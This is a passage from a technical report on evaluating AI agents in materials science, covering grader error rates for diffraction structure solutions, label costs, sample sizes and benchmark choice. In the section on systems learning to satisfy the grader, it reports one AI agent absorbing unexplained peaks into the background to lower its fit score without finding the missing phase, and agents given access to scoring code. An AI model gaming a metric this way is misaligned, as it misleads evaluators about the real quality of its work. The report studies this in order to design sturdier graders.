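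An automated process compared the judge's decisions on practice problems with the correct answers and used the results to expand the judge's instructions from 102 words to 415. The final version tells the judge to look for unexplained peaks, impossible distances between atoms and other ways of arranging the elements, but not to demand another attempt just because some untested structure is conceivable.

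### Two hundred attempts with known answers

Because pXRD-Bench has hidden answers, the team could measure how often these graders were wrong. They used the best agent's 200 attempts, of which 141 contained the correct structure and 59 did not. (The agent's benchmark score was 138, which leaves out three attempts where only an alternative answer was correct.)

| Grader | Right answers accepted, out of 141 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 59 | Correct decisions |
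|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off: Rwp of 5.924% or less | 69 (49%) | 1 (1.7%) | 63.5% |
| Judge with original instructions | 68 (48%) | 1 (1.7%) | 63.0% |
| Looser cut-off: Rwp of 6.66% or less | 97 (69%) | 7 (11.9%) | 74.5% |
| Judge with tuned instructions | 103 (73%) | 7 (11.9%) | 77.5% |
| Accepting everything, for comparison | 141 (100%) | 59 (100%) | 70.5% |

The last column is a poor guide to a grader's quality. Most answers in this test were right, so a grader that accepts everything ranks ahead of the strict cut-off, which made only one false pass.

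Chen and colleagues chose both cut-offs after the fact, to give each as many false passes as one of the judges. This favours the cut-offs, because nobody could have known in advance to use 5.924%. Even so, the judge with the original instructions did no better than the strict cut-off, and the tuned judge accepted only six more right answers than the looser cut-off. Tuning mainly made the judge more lenient, so it accepted 35 more right answers and six more wrong ones.

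A lenient judge suits the team's purpose, which was to decide when an agent should try again. The agent solved 13 of the 20 problems on its first attempts. When it retried the problems where the judge had rejected its answer, the total rose to 17 after one more round and 18 after two.

### When right answers are rare

About seven in ten of the answers in that test were right, but a laboratory that is looking for new structures may face much worse odds. As with stability screens, this lowers the share of accepted answers that are right:

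share right = bt / [bt + (1 − b)f]

Here b is the base rate, the share of all answers that are right. The grader accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers and 100 of them are right. At the rates in the test, the tuned judge would accept 73 of the right answers and 107 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 41% of the answers it accepted would be right. The strict cut-off would accept 49 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 76% of the answers it accepted would be right.

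| Base rate | Right answers among those the tuned judge accepts | Right answers among those the strict cut-off accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 70.5%, as in the test | 94% | 99% |
| 50% | 86% | 97% |
| 10% | 41% | 76% |
| 1% | 6% | 23% |

The strict cut-off achieves this by rejecting half of the right answers. That is a reasonable trade-off if each accepted answer leads to months of further work, but not if an expert will check every accepted answer anyway and the main worry is missing a discovery.

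The 10% base rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured the rate for newly made powders. A rate that low is plausible, since Leeman and colleagues thought only 5% of the A-Lab's targets had come out as predicted. The calculation also assumes that the error rates, which come from clean simulated patterns, would be the same for new samples.

The 76% is especially uncertain because it depends on a single false pass. With two false passes, it would have been 62%. One false pass in 59 is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%, and at that rate fewer than four in ten accepted answers would be right. A laboratory would also have to choose its cut-off before seeing the answers.

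### Adding fit and structure together

Some graders give points for several things instead of a single verdict. For practice problems that simulate mixtures, Chen and colleagues use this score:

Q = 100[0.6/(1 + D) + 0.4S]

D measures the misfit between the submitted pattern and the noise-free simulated pattern, and is about 1 when the typical misfit is as large as the noise. Using the noise-free pattern means a system gains nothing by fitting the noise, but it also limits the score to simulated data. S runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for finding the right phases, placing their atoms accurately and estimating their amounts. Serious physical faults, such as atoms less than 0.8 Å apart, reduce the whole score to zero.

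| Submission | D | S | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit, everything right | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Misfit as large as the noise, structures right | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Larger misfit, structures right | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Perfect fit, no credit for structures | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The last two submissions tie because the score is a sum, so a good fit can make up for wrong structures. A perfect fit with no correct structure is unlikely, because the structures largely determine the pattern, but a system could come close where two elements scatter X-rays almost equally. Setting a minimum for each part would prevent this. Wu and Sun similarly give zero to any analysis that fails their execution or physical checks. Publishing D and S separately would let readers apply their own weights.

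### Fifteen tungstate powders

Chen and colleagues then moved on to real mixtures, for which nobody can calculate D or S. They took 15 measured patterns from the Precursor Genome, a collection of furnace reactions. In each reaction, chemists heated tungsten oxide, WO₃, with a compound of one other metal, such as copper or strontium, at 200 to 900 °C. The collection includes an interpretation of every pattern, listing the phases and their amounts, which the team used only for comparison.

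The agent was GPT-5.6 Sol with diffraction software. It received the pattern, the formulas of the two starting materials, the furnace temperature and a description of the instrument. It had to find the phases and their amounts without knowing how many phases there were. A program then reopened the saved fit and recalculated Rwp, so the score did not depend on the agent's report.

The team compared five versions of the agent. The basic version had no extra help. The guided version had 331 words of advice and a search tool, both written by another agent that had studied failures on simulated mixtures with known answers. In one of those mixtures, the solver had missed Ca₃WO₆ three times because its library had no structure for it. The search tool finds known structures with similar formulas, and the agent can then substitute the right elements into them. On the six practice problems used to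 develop the guidance, it raised the average Q from 50 to 74.

A third version had no guidance but could read the practice framework, which included a description of the laboratory, the simulator and the scoring code. The last two versions had this access plus either the original guidance or new advice written for an agent that already had it.

| Version | Average Rwp over 15 patterns | Attempts that found Sr₂WO₅ in the strontium sample |
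|---|---|---|
| Basic | 7.90% | 0 of 9 |
| Guidance | 6.71% | 3 of 9 |
| Framework access | 5.98% | 0 of 9 |
| Framework access and guidance | 6.49% | 5 of 9 |
| Framework access and new advice | 6.44% | 1 of 9 |
| Deposited interpretation | 12.59% | Lists the phase |

The averages come from three attempts per pattern. The team added six more attempts on the strontium sample after noticing that the versions differed there.

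The deposited interpretation of the copper sample has seven phases, two of them forms of WO₃, and an Rwp of 45%. The basic and guided agents made three attempts each, and all six found the same two phases, about 97% copper tungstate (CuWO₄) and the rest WO₃. The average Rwp was 6.8% for the basic agent and 5.4% for the guided agent. A grader that used the deposited interpretation as the correct answer would fail all six attempts for missing most of the phases.

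The ratio of copper to tungsten gives another reason to doubt the deposit. The starting powders nominally contained one copper atom per tungsten atom. The deposited weights imply a ratio of about 1.3, while the agents' weights imply 0.96 or 0.97. Glass or an unidentified phase could contain the missing tungsten, but the agents' simpler answer accounts for both the ratio and the peaks.

In the strontium sample, the deposit is probably right about the disputed phase. It lists 24.8% by weight of Sr₂WO₅, whose structure was missing from the agents' library. In one successful attempt, the guided agent started from a known barium rhenium oxide, Ba₂ReO₅, replaced the barium with strontium and the rhenium with tungsten, and fitted the result to the pattern. In its first two successes, it estimated the phase at 24.9% and 25.9% of the sample, with Rwp values of 7.1% and 7.9%, about half the deposit's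 15.8%. The agent had not seen the deposit, so the agreement is good evidence, although both interpretations depend on the same measurement.

Counting the elements also supports the presence of the phase. A sample containing only SrWO₄ and leftover WO₃ would have more tungsten than strontium. If the starting powders had equal numbers of strontium and tungsten atoms, the sample must therefore also contain a phase with more strontium than tungsten. A grader could make this check without a label.

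The deposit and the agents disagreed about other samples as well:

| Sample | Deposited interpretation | Basic and guided agents, six attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 15.3% Pb₃WO₆; Rwp 11.5% | Never found Pb₃WO₆; average Rwp 12.5% and 12.6% |
| Magnesium | No MgO; Rwp 13.1% | 7.0–7.6% MgO every time; average Rwp 9.0% and 7.4% |
| Zinc | No ZnO; Rwp 15.7% | 6.9–7.6% ZnO every time; average Rwp 10.1% and 5.2% |
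| Calcium | 13.5% CaCO₃; Rwp 18.3% | 27.7–33.8% CaCO₃ every time; average Rwp 7.9% and 7.8% |

Magnesium oxide and zinc oxide were starting materials, so finding some left over would be unsurprising. For lead, the deposit fits slightly better than the agents' answers and may well be right. Always trusting the deposits or always trusting the residuals would therefore not suit every sample, and some samples need another measurement.

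### Why average fit and phase recovery disagree

With framework access alone, the agent achieved the best average Rwp but never found Sr₂WO₅. Adding guidance worsened the average, but the agent then found the phase in five of nine attempts. Which version ranks higher therefore depends on whether the scoring rule uses average Rwp or detection of Sr₂WO₅.

On the strontium sample, the two rules mostly agree. With both access and guidance, five attempts found Sr₂WO₅. These included all four attempts with an Rwp below 8%, so choosing the attempt with the lowest Rwp would have found the phase. The fifth got stuck in a poor fit at 13.4%. Over all nine attempts, the average Rwp on this sample was 10.8% with the guidance and 11.7% without it.

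The disagreement comes from averaging over the panel. Finding Sr₂WO₅ typically lowered Rwp from about 12% to 7%, but the strontium sample is one of 15. Even if every attempt had found the phase, the panel average would have fallen by a third of a percentage point, less than the half-point gap between the two versions.

On most of the other patterns, the guidance made the fit slightly worse. It encouraged simple backgrounds, with a median of eight adjustable coefficients compared with 16 for framework access alone. A more flexible background follows the measurement more closely whether or not the phases are right, so it can hide the weak peaks of a missing phase. A simple background is less likely to do this, but it can fit the rest of the pattern badly.

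A laboratory that mostly measures familiar mixtures might reasonably prefer the version with the best average fit, while one looking for unexpected products should give more weight to phase recovery. The evidence for the second choice is thin, because all nine attempts used the same strontium powder. The versions also ran on different dates, and their average time per attempt ranged from 27 minutes for the basic agent to about 67 for access with guidance.

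### When a system learns to satisfy the grader

The error rates in the 200-attempt test describe single attempts that the graders had not helped to select. They become less reliable once a system can retry until it passes. Suppose an agent submits eight wrong answers to a problem. If each grader's mistakes are independent, the tuned judge has a 64% chance of accepting at least one wrong answer, and the strict cut-off has a 13% chance.

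Training makes this worse because the system learns from each false pass. At a 10% base rate, 59% of the answers the tuned judge accepted and rewarded would be wrong. A model trained on those rewards would learn to produce whatever the accepted wrong answers have in common, and the false-pass rate would rise. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on learned rewards in which choosing from more and more candidates eventually lowered true performance even as the reward rose.

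Refining a structure by program can have a similar effect, since refinement also optimises for fit. Chen and colleagues refined the structures proposed by PXRDGen, the best specialised model on their benchmark. On the first 100 problems, the median residual fell from 94% to 52%, but the number of correct first answers also fell, from 47 to 32. On the other 100 problems, the number of correct first answers fell from 17 to 6.

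Refinement does not always do this. It helped most predictions in PXRDGen's original tests, and in Chen and colleagues' test it raised another program, Ab-PXRD-Solver, from 62 correct answers to 64. Ab-PXRD-Solver's structures fitted much better before refinement, with a median residual of 37% on the first 100 problems, so small adjustments were probably more likely to move them towards the right answer. Numerical problems in the refinement may also explain some of PXRDGen's losses.

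On the strontium sample, Claude Opus 5 produced a two-phase fit that had an Rwp of about 15.8% and left 12 peaks unexplained. It then added those peaks to the background, which lowered Rwp to 9.7% without identifying the missing phase. It reported both figures, but a grader that used only the final Rwp would rank this answer above all nine attempts by the basic agent, which had Rwp values from 12.5% to 18.7%.

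The results for framework access are harder to interpret because the agent could read both the simulator and the scoring code. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the scientific knowledge in the simulator, such as its models of background and peak shape, but the experiment does not separate this effect from that of seeing the scoring code. An evaluator who wants to measure scientific skill should provide the simulator without the scoring code.

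### Auditing a grader before use

An evaluator can look for these problems before relying on a grader:

1. Write down what a pass is supposed to establish and whether a false pass or a false fail would cost more. A grader for routine phase identification may need different limits from one that supports claims of new materials.
2. Collect right and wrong answers to problems with independently known solutions, such as simulated patterns and weighed mixtures. Use real attempts by the systems under test, because random wrong structures are too easy to reject.
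3. Add deliberate near misses, such as an ordered version of a disordered crystal, a mixture with its smallest phase left out and a fit with extra background peaks. Include right answers in unfamiliar forms too, such as the same crystal described with a doubled cell.
4. Set thresholds and instructions using some of the answers, then measure the error rates on others. Chen and colleagues reserved ten practice cases for a final check of their judge, but only three of them were wrong answers. A judge with a 12% false-pass rate would reject all three about two times in three.
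5. Report the false-pass and false-fail rates separately, with the counts behind them. Then calculate what share of accepted answers would be right at several plausible base rates.
6. Repeat the scoring with other reasonable tolerances and weights. If two systems change places, report that the ranking depends on the rule.
7. Apply the same checks to the labels. The copper deposit would fail both a test of fit and a count of its elements, so no system should lose marks for disagreeing with it until someone has measured the sample again.
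8. Ask someone to get wrong answers past the grader, and keep a second grader that plays no part in training. If a system's score rises on the first grader but not on the second, inspect its new answers by hand and measure the error rates again on those.

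## Paying for ground truth: costs, repeats and sample size

To audit a grader, an evaluator needs labels that are more reliable than the grader's. Labels for simulated patterns take only computing time to produce, but labels for real powders require paying for furnaces, instruments and specialists. The budget therefore limits how many targets an evaluation can include, which in turn limits how small a difference between two AI systems it can detect.

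### What one label costs

Universities often publish what they charge for the use of their instruments. In Colorado State University's *ARC Rates* (2026), an hour of powder diffraction costs $24 for the university's own researchers, $36 for academics elsewhere and $114 for companies. The University of Puerto Rico's *Crystallography and Composition Core (CEC)* lists $140 an hour for external users. Other facilities charge by the sample. The University of Texas at Austin's *XRD pricing & Services* lists $80 for a scan that staff run and check against databases of known structures. Brandon University's *Service Fee Schedule 2026* (2026) lists $60 for research and $150 for industry with Rietveld refinement included, presumably in Canadian dollars.

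Prices for computed labels are harder to compare. Dairaghi, in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, reports that one AI-guided DFT screen used about $2.50 of electricity for each compound it identified, not counting the cost of the computers.

The hourly rates below are Colorado State's for academics from other institutions.

| Label | Money | Time | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
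| Energy from a learned model | Less than a DFT calculation | Minutes | Very little |
| DFT calculation | About $2.50 of electricity per compound identified in one screen | Hours to days | Supercomputer time |
| Furnace run | $127 an hour for staff to prepare samples, plus powders and furnace | Four hours at full temperature in the A-Lab, plus heating and cooling | Furnace space |
| Laboratory XRD | $36 an hour, or $60–80 a sample | Eight minutes in the A-Lab | Very little |
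| Expert refinement | $160 an hour | Often hours for a difficult mixture | Specialists |
| Elemental analysis | $170 an hour for a whole powder, $105 for single grains in an electron microscope | Hours | Trained operators |
| Synchrotron or neutron diffraction | Usually free at public facilities for researchers who publish | Often months from proposal to measurement | Beam time, which facilities award by competition |
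| Magnetic or electrical property | $27–30 an hour | Hours to days | Samples pure enough to be worth measuring |

Interpreting a scan costs far more than running it. At $36 an hour, an eight-minute scan costs less than $5, so scanning all 353 of the A-Lab's samples would cost about $1,700. An hour of expert analysis for each sample would add $56,000. Language models could reduce this cost, although somebody still has to measure how often they are wrong. Wu and Sun's 1,340 benchmark runs used an average of about 467,000 tokens each, which probably costs much less than an hour of a specialist's time.

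Computed labels are much cheaper, so researchers can produce far more of them. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2024) describes 118 million structures with DFT energies and forces. The A-Lab would need over 15,000 years to make that many samples at 21 a day.

### What to repeat

A single label doesn't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the work. Each kind of repeat reveals a different source of variation.

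| Repeat | What stays the same | What a different result points to |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis | The measured pattern | Choices by the analyst or the software |
| The scan, with the sample left in place | The powder and how it sits in the holder | Counting noise or instrument drift |
| The scan, after reloading the holder | The powder | Packing, grain orientation, sample height or uneven mixing |
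| The synthesis, in the same laboratory | The recipe and equipment | Weighing, mixing, furnace temperature or evaporation |
| The synthesis, in another laboratory | The written recipe | Suppliers, humidity, equipment or steps that nobody wrote down |
| The AI system's attempt | The task | Randomness in the system's answers |

The cheapest repeat is often not the most useful. Suppose that syntheses from one recipe vary in yield with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and scans of one powder with a standard deviation of 4. With s samples and m scans in total, divided equally among the samples, the standard error of the average yield is

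√(64/s + 16/m)

Scanning three samples once each gives a smaller error (5.2 points) than scanning one sample nine times (8.1 points), and takes a third as many scans. Neither design would reveal a mistake that the analyst makes every time.

Some variation appears only when another laboratory tries the recipe. aleonescu's post *Material discovery is accelerating, but experiments’ reproducibility is not* gives the example of metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals, where the chemical supplier was the biggest cause of variation. The post proposes a pilot study in which three scientists in each of ten laboratories would make five simple materials at two scales, for a total of 300 syntheses before anyone repeats one under identical conditions.

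Calculated energies also vary with the settings used. Barroso-Luque and colleagues recalculated 423 compounds with DFT settings slightly different from those of the Materials Project. The formation energies differed by 13.5 meV per atom on average, which is enough to move some compounds across a strict stability cut-off.

Trying several recipes for one target also adds less information than trying new targets, because a target that is hard to make will defeat most of its recipes. For an average of m recipes per target, a standard approximation is

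effective number = total recipes / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same target. The A-Lab tried about 6.2 recipes per target. If ρ were 0.5, its 353 recipes would give about as much information on the recipe success rate as 98 independent ones.

### When a failed synthesis is informative

A failed synthesis is evidence against a prediction only if the procedure could have worked. Montoya, Grimley and colleagues (2024), in *How the AI-assisted discovery and synthesis of a ternary oxide*, checked this with control phases, known compounds made from the same elements as the targets. They tried two predicted compositions in each of six combinations of two metals and oxygen, heating the powders and recording the changes with X-rays. None of the 12 predicted crystals formed, but the mixture of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen produced two previously unreported phases.

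Control phases appeared in four of the six systems, though in one of these they appeared only in follow-up experiments. In those four, the team knew that the metals could react under its conditions. The other two systems, magnesium–ruthenium and calcium–silver, had no known compounds of both metals with oxygen. A failure in either system could mean that the predicted compound is unstable or that the procedure was unsuitable. Silver oxide, for example, decomposes at 200–300 °C, well below the temperatures that many solid-state reactions need.

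A control phase isn't conclusive, because the target may need more time or oxygen than the control. Many of the predicted compounds also required metals to take unusual charges, which are hard to achieve in air.

The A-Lab's failures had several different causes:

- Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ formed once people reprocessed the powders, so the original recipes had not given them a fair test.
- Every attempt at CaCr₂P₂O₉ failed because a phosphate precursor evaporated, which left the mixture with the wrong composition.
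- Attempts at La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that DFT places 120 meV per atom above the hull. Szymanski and colleagues concluded that the calculation was probably wrong and that the target may not be stable after all.

An evaluator should record these causes separately. A system that chose the volatile precursor made a mistake, but one that only proposed the crystal did not. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) warns that giving different kinds of failure the same low score can teach an optimiser the wrong relationship between an action and its result.

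The shortage of published failures inflates any success rate based on the literature. Suppose chemists try 1,000 recipes and 300 work, the same 30% success rate as in the A-Lab. If they publish every success and one failure in 20, the literature will contain 300 successes and 35 failures, an apparent success rate of about 90%. A benchmark built from those papers would also contain few recipes that a good system should reject. Robotic laboratories can help because they record every attempt, but their failures are useful only if the record also shows what the robots did.

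### How many targets a comparison needs

A success rate from a few dozen targets is uncertain even if every label is right. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. For a success rate p from n targets, one good version, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For the A-Lab, it gives these results:

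| Count | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 41 of 58 | 71% | 58–81% |
| Corrected: 36 of 57 | 63% | 50–74% |
| Corrected, with the four inconclusive compounds as successes: 40 of 57 | 70% | 57–80% |
| Targets with no earlier report, human help included: 4 of 13 | 31% | 13–58% |

The correction lowered the rate by eight points, but both intervals are over 20 points wide. The intervals also assume that the targets are a random sample of the materials of interest, but the A-Lab's were not, because the team chose compounds with readily available precursors. The intervals don't account for wrong labels either.

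Comparing two systems takes many more targets. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size, and use a test that reports a false difference 5% of the time. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, each system needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

targets. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For rates of 50% and 60%, n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385. A slightly more accurate formula gives 388, and the table uses that version. The last column assumes the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days.

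| True success rates | Targets per system | Time to test both systems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 39 | 23 days |
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 55 days |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | Over seven months |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 | Two and a half years |

Detecting a difference half as large between two systems takes roughly four times as many targets. A materials benchmark with 50 targets can therefore distinguish a good system from a poor one, but it is unlikely to rank two good ones reliably.

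Giving both systems the same targets can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. The comparison then depends only on the targets where one system succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the better system succeeds where the other fails on 15% of the targets, and the reverse happens on 5%. The difference is still ten points, but 155 shared targets are now enough. That takes 310 attempts, or about three months of work, instead of 776 attempts. The reduction disappears if one system's success on a target doesn't help predict the other's.

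Small counts can also make progress look more certain than it is. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, describe a search for lithium conductors in which AI agents chose most of the samples. They report that the success rate rose about fourfold, from 1.33% of the first 75 samples the agents proposed (one success) to 5.33% of the last 75 (four successes). If five successes fell at random among 150 samples, a split at least that uneven would happen 37% of the time. The agents may well have improved, but these counts are weak evidence of it.

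### Checking a random part of the cheap labels

An evaluator who cannot afford expert labels for everything can label all the samples cheaply, have an expert check a random part and use the errors to correct the total. The corrected success rate is

cheap success rate + (false fails found − false passes found) / number checked

Suppose software analyses 1,000 samples and passes 600. An expert checks 100 chosen at random, of which the software passed 60 and failed 40. The expert rejects 15 of the 60 that passed and accepts 3 of the 40 that failed. The correction is (3 − 15)/100, or −12 points, so the estimated success rate is 48% instead of 60%.

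The 95% interval is about 8 points either way. The expert's 100 labels alone would give about 10, so the 900 unchecked samples helped only a little, because the software was wrong on 18% of the samples. If the expert had overturned only four passes and one fail, the interval would have been about 5 points either way, which would take roughly 360 expert labels without the software.

The samples to check have to be chosen at random. If the expert had looked only at samples that the software passed, the three false fails would have gone unnoticed. According to Dairaghi, the A-Lab group now has software that flags ambiguous results for human review. This is a good way to correct individual labels, but the error rate among flagged results does not apply to the others. To estimate the overall error rate, the group would also need to check a random selection of the unflagged results.

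The best share to check depends on costs:

share = √[(c₁/c₂) × D/(V − D)]

Here c₁ is the cost of producing one cheaply labelled sample, and c₂ is the extra cost of an expert's check. V is the variance of the true outcomes, and D is the variance of the differences between the expert's and the software's results. In the first example, V is 0.25 and D is 0.166. If the samples already exist, c₁ might be $5 for a scan and c₂ might be $160, and the expert should check about a quarter of the samples. If each sample also costs $100 to make, the formula gives a share above 1, so the laboratory should make fewer samples and have the expert check them all. Partial checking saves the most money when the cheap label is very accurate or when candidates cost almost nothing to produce, as in computational screening.

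### Open Catalyst Experiments 2024

*Open Catalyst Experiments 2024 (OCx24)* (Abed, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is one of the largest attempts to connect computed properties with new measurements for catalysts, materials that speed up chemical reactions. The team, from Meta, the University of Toronto and the equipment company VSParticle, made samples for two reactions driven by electricity: producing hydrogen from water and converting carbon dioxide into other chemicals.

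| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Materials with computed surface properties | 19,406 |
| Computed relaxations | 685 million |
| Samples made | 572 |
| Electrodes tested, including replicates | 441 |
| Distinct preparations among them | 230 |
| Data points left after averaging samples of similar composition | 179 |
| Data points where XRD and elemental analysis matched a known or computed crystal | 43 |

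There were more than a million computed relaxations for every sample. The matching rule was loose, since it accepted an Rwp of up to 40% if one phase made up at least 70% of the sample by weight. Even so, only about a quarter of the data points had a match. For the rest, the team used computed properties of the materials with the closest composition.

The computed properties were adsorption energies, which measure how strongly molecules stick to a surface. The team trained models to predict the measurements from these energies, then tested them on combinations of metals left out of the training data. They reported R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions explain. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

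For hydrogen production, a simple model using two adsorption energies had an R² of 0.59. A model using only basic facts about the elements, such as atomic mass and radius, reached 0.53, so the compute-intensive adsorption calculations added little on this test. They made more difference when the team applied both models to all 19,406 materials. The model with adsorption energies ranked platinum, a well-known catalyst for this reaction, near the top, although the training data contained no platinum. The other model ranked about half the materials above platinum.

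The platinum result is encouraging, but platinum is only one material, and it was already known to perform well. The same model predicted that 3,869 materials, a fifth of the total, would perform about as well as platinum or better. Only 436 of them contain no precious metals. Someone would have to make and test the materials to find out how many of the predictions are right.

Predictions for carbon dioxide were much worse. For combinations of metals absent from the training data, R² was 0.22 for hydrogen (a by-product), 0.18 for liquids and 0 for carbon monoxide. When the training data included other samples containing the same metals, R² was 0.43 to 0.46. An evaluator who split the samples at random would therefore have greatly overestimated how well the model works on new materials.

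The team also used 297 replicates to measure the noise. For hydrogen production, samples of nearly the same composition differed with a standard deviation of 0.043 volts. No model can be expected to predict a single measurement more closely than that, so without replicates an evaluator could mistake measurement noise for model error.

### What autonomous laboratories have made cheaper

Robots have reduced the labour of weighing, mixing and moving samples, and they can work at night. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Robots are also more consistent. *Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* (2026) points out that no person can use a pipette in exactly the same way every time. These advantages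 should make repeats cheaper and more informative.

The savings are largest for reactions in liquids. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a system called Rainbow, whose four robotic modules carried out 3,648 nanocrystal syntheses. Powders are slower because they must spend hours in a furnace. The newer laboratory that Fei and colleagues describe works inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box to protect materials that air would damage. Dispensing, mixing, grinding and preparing one sample for XRD take 76 minutes, but a heating cycle averages 21 hours. Two furnaces with room for six samples each could in principle process nearly 14 samples a day, but the laboratory made 352 in 53 days, or fewer than seven a day.

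Furnaces may run below capacity partly because samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating programme. Two AI systems that propose the same number of recipes may therefore need very different amounts of furnace time, so an evaluator should decide whether to give each system the same number of samples or the same furnace hours.

People still supervise the robots. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, the A-Lab's work can stop. Sisson describes graduate students who get an alert at night, log in from bed and try to fix the problem using the laboratory's cameras. Szymanski and colleagues reported an average exception rate of about 3.9% across the A-Lab's stations over a year and a half. People also loaded the powders and cleaned the sample holders. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that faults a person would correct intuitively can stop an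 automated workflow. If such faults affect one system's samples more than another's, they will bias the comparison unless the evaluator reruns the affected samples.

Setting up a laboratory for a new kind of experiment remains expensive. Aspuru-Guzik (2026) says in *Self-Building Labs* that it still takes extensive manual engineering, and presents a system that designs and configures its own equipment. The demonstration included a real synthesis of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals). If the system works more widely, it could reduce the cost of starting an evaluation in a new field, though not the time each sample spends in a furnace.

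Only some parts of verification have become cheaper. In Fei and colleagues' laboratory, people seal each XRD sample under a film by hand before it goes to an instrument outside the box. The team says full automation is feasible, but chose a partly manual process because of cost, robustness and flexibility. The laboratory's only measurements are XRD and electrical conductivity. The AI agents often attributed high conductivity to how the metal atoms were ordered, which nobody could check with the available instruments.

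One of the best conductors showed the same limitation. Its samples contained 15–30% by weight of another phase, Li₃YCl₆ or Li₃InCl₆, both already known to conduct lithium well. The agents were looking for materials with a different structure, spinel, and proposed several experiments to remove the impurity. They never removed it completely while keeping the high conductivity, which suggests that the impurity was responsible for the conductivity. The robots had already made samples and recorded their conductivity, but working out which material was responsible took many more samples.

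## Choosing an evaluation that measures progress in one domain

A laboratory that can afford only a few dozen reliable labels a year has to decide what to use them for and which cheaper scores to track in the meantime. It could use science questions, diffraction benchmarks, blind tests or a single measured property, such as the temperature at which a material becomes a superconductor.

### Five criteria

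An evaluation should measure what matters to the decision it informs. A laboratory choosing a model to analyse its diffraction patterns needs a test on which the models that score higher also produce better analyses. XRD-Bench's written questions would be a poor choice, because the model that came third on complete analyses came seventh on the questions.

A team also needs scores often enough to guide its work. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Materials research has the same problem as biomedicine. If a team changes its software fifty times a year but gets only one score, it cannot tell which changes helped.

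An evaluation should leave room for models to improve. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, in November 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. If every good model scores 98% on a test, the test cannot be used to rank them. A test can also be too hard to be useful. For example, six of seven models scored zero on Material Discovery Bench's count of plausible recipes.

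The system being tested should not have seen the answers. Abram (2026) points out in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* that answers can leak through training data or through a web search during the test. A test that uses solved problems may measure only whether the system can find the solution, while an unsolved problem may have no answer to grade against. Abram's preferred remedies include problems with a planted answer, such as a pattern simulated from an unpublished structure. Evaluators can also keep their questions private. Fedus said on a podcast covered by 机器之心 that he had his own quantum mechanics question, which models answered badly until reasoning models arrived, though one question is too few to measure progress.

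Finally, an evaluator should ask how a system could raise its score without getting better at the job. The last column of the table gives one way for each of the main options.

| Option | What a high score shows | What it misses | Time for a result | An easy way to inflate the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Knowledge and reasoning on clearly stated problems | Work with real samples and messy data | Minutes | Train on the published answers |
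| Pattern reading | Skill at finding phases or structures | Whether the system can propose or make a material | Minutes to hours | Guess the most common structure for the formula |
| Blind syntheses | Recipes that work for unfamiliar targets | Whether the products are useful | Weeks | Pick easy targets |
| Measured property | A sample with a useful property | Which phase is responsible | Days to years | Report the luckiest of many readings |

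### Science question sets

*FrontierScience*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues, presents a question set that OpenAI built because models had nearly mastered the older ones. It has two tracks. For the Olympiad track, 42 former medallists and national coaches wrote problems with short answers. For the Research track, 45 scientists wrote problems that should take a PhD researcher at least three to five hours. GPT-5 marks each Research answer against a ten-point list of criteria, and an answer needs at least seven points to count as a success.

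At launch, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad track and 25% on the Research track, where the older GPT-5 did equally well. Both models are now several releases out of date. OpenAI published 160 questions and kept the rest private to check for contamination, since a model that does much better on the published questions has probably seen them. OpenAI also discarded or rewrote problems that its own models solved, so it expects the test to be harder for those models than for other companies' models.

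The set of published Research problems is too small to measure progress in one domain. Only 20 of them are in chemistry, so each is worth five percentage points of the chemistry score. If a model solved five, the 95% confidence interval for its solve rate would run from 11% to 47%. None of the problems involves a physical sample.

*SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, is closer to the decision laboratories make every week about what to try next. Its 405 questions come from experiments published after March 2025. The model is given a description of an experiment and has to predict the result. Models were right 14–26% of the time, and human experts about 20%.

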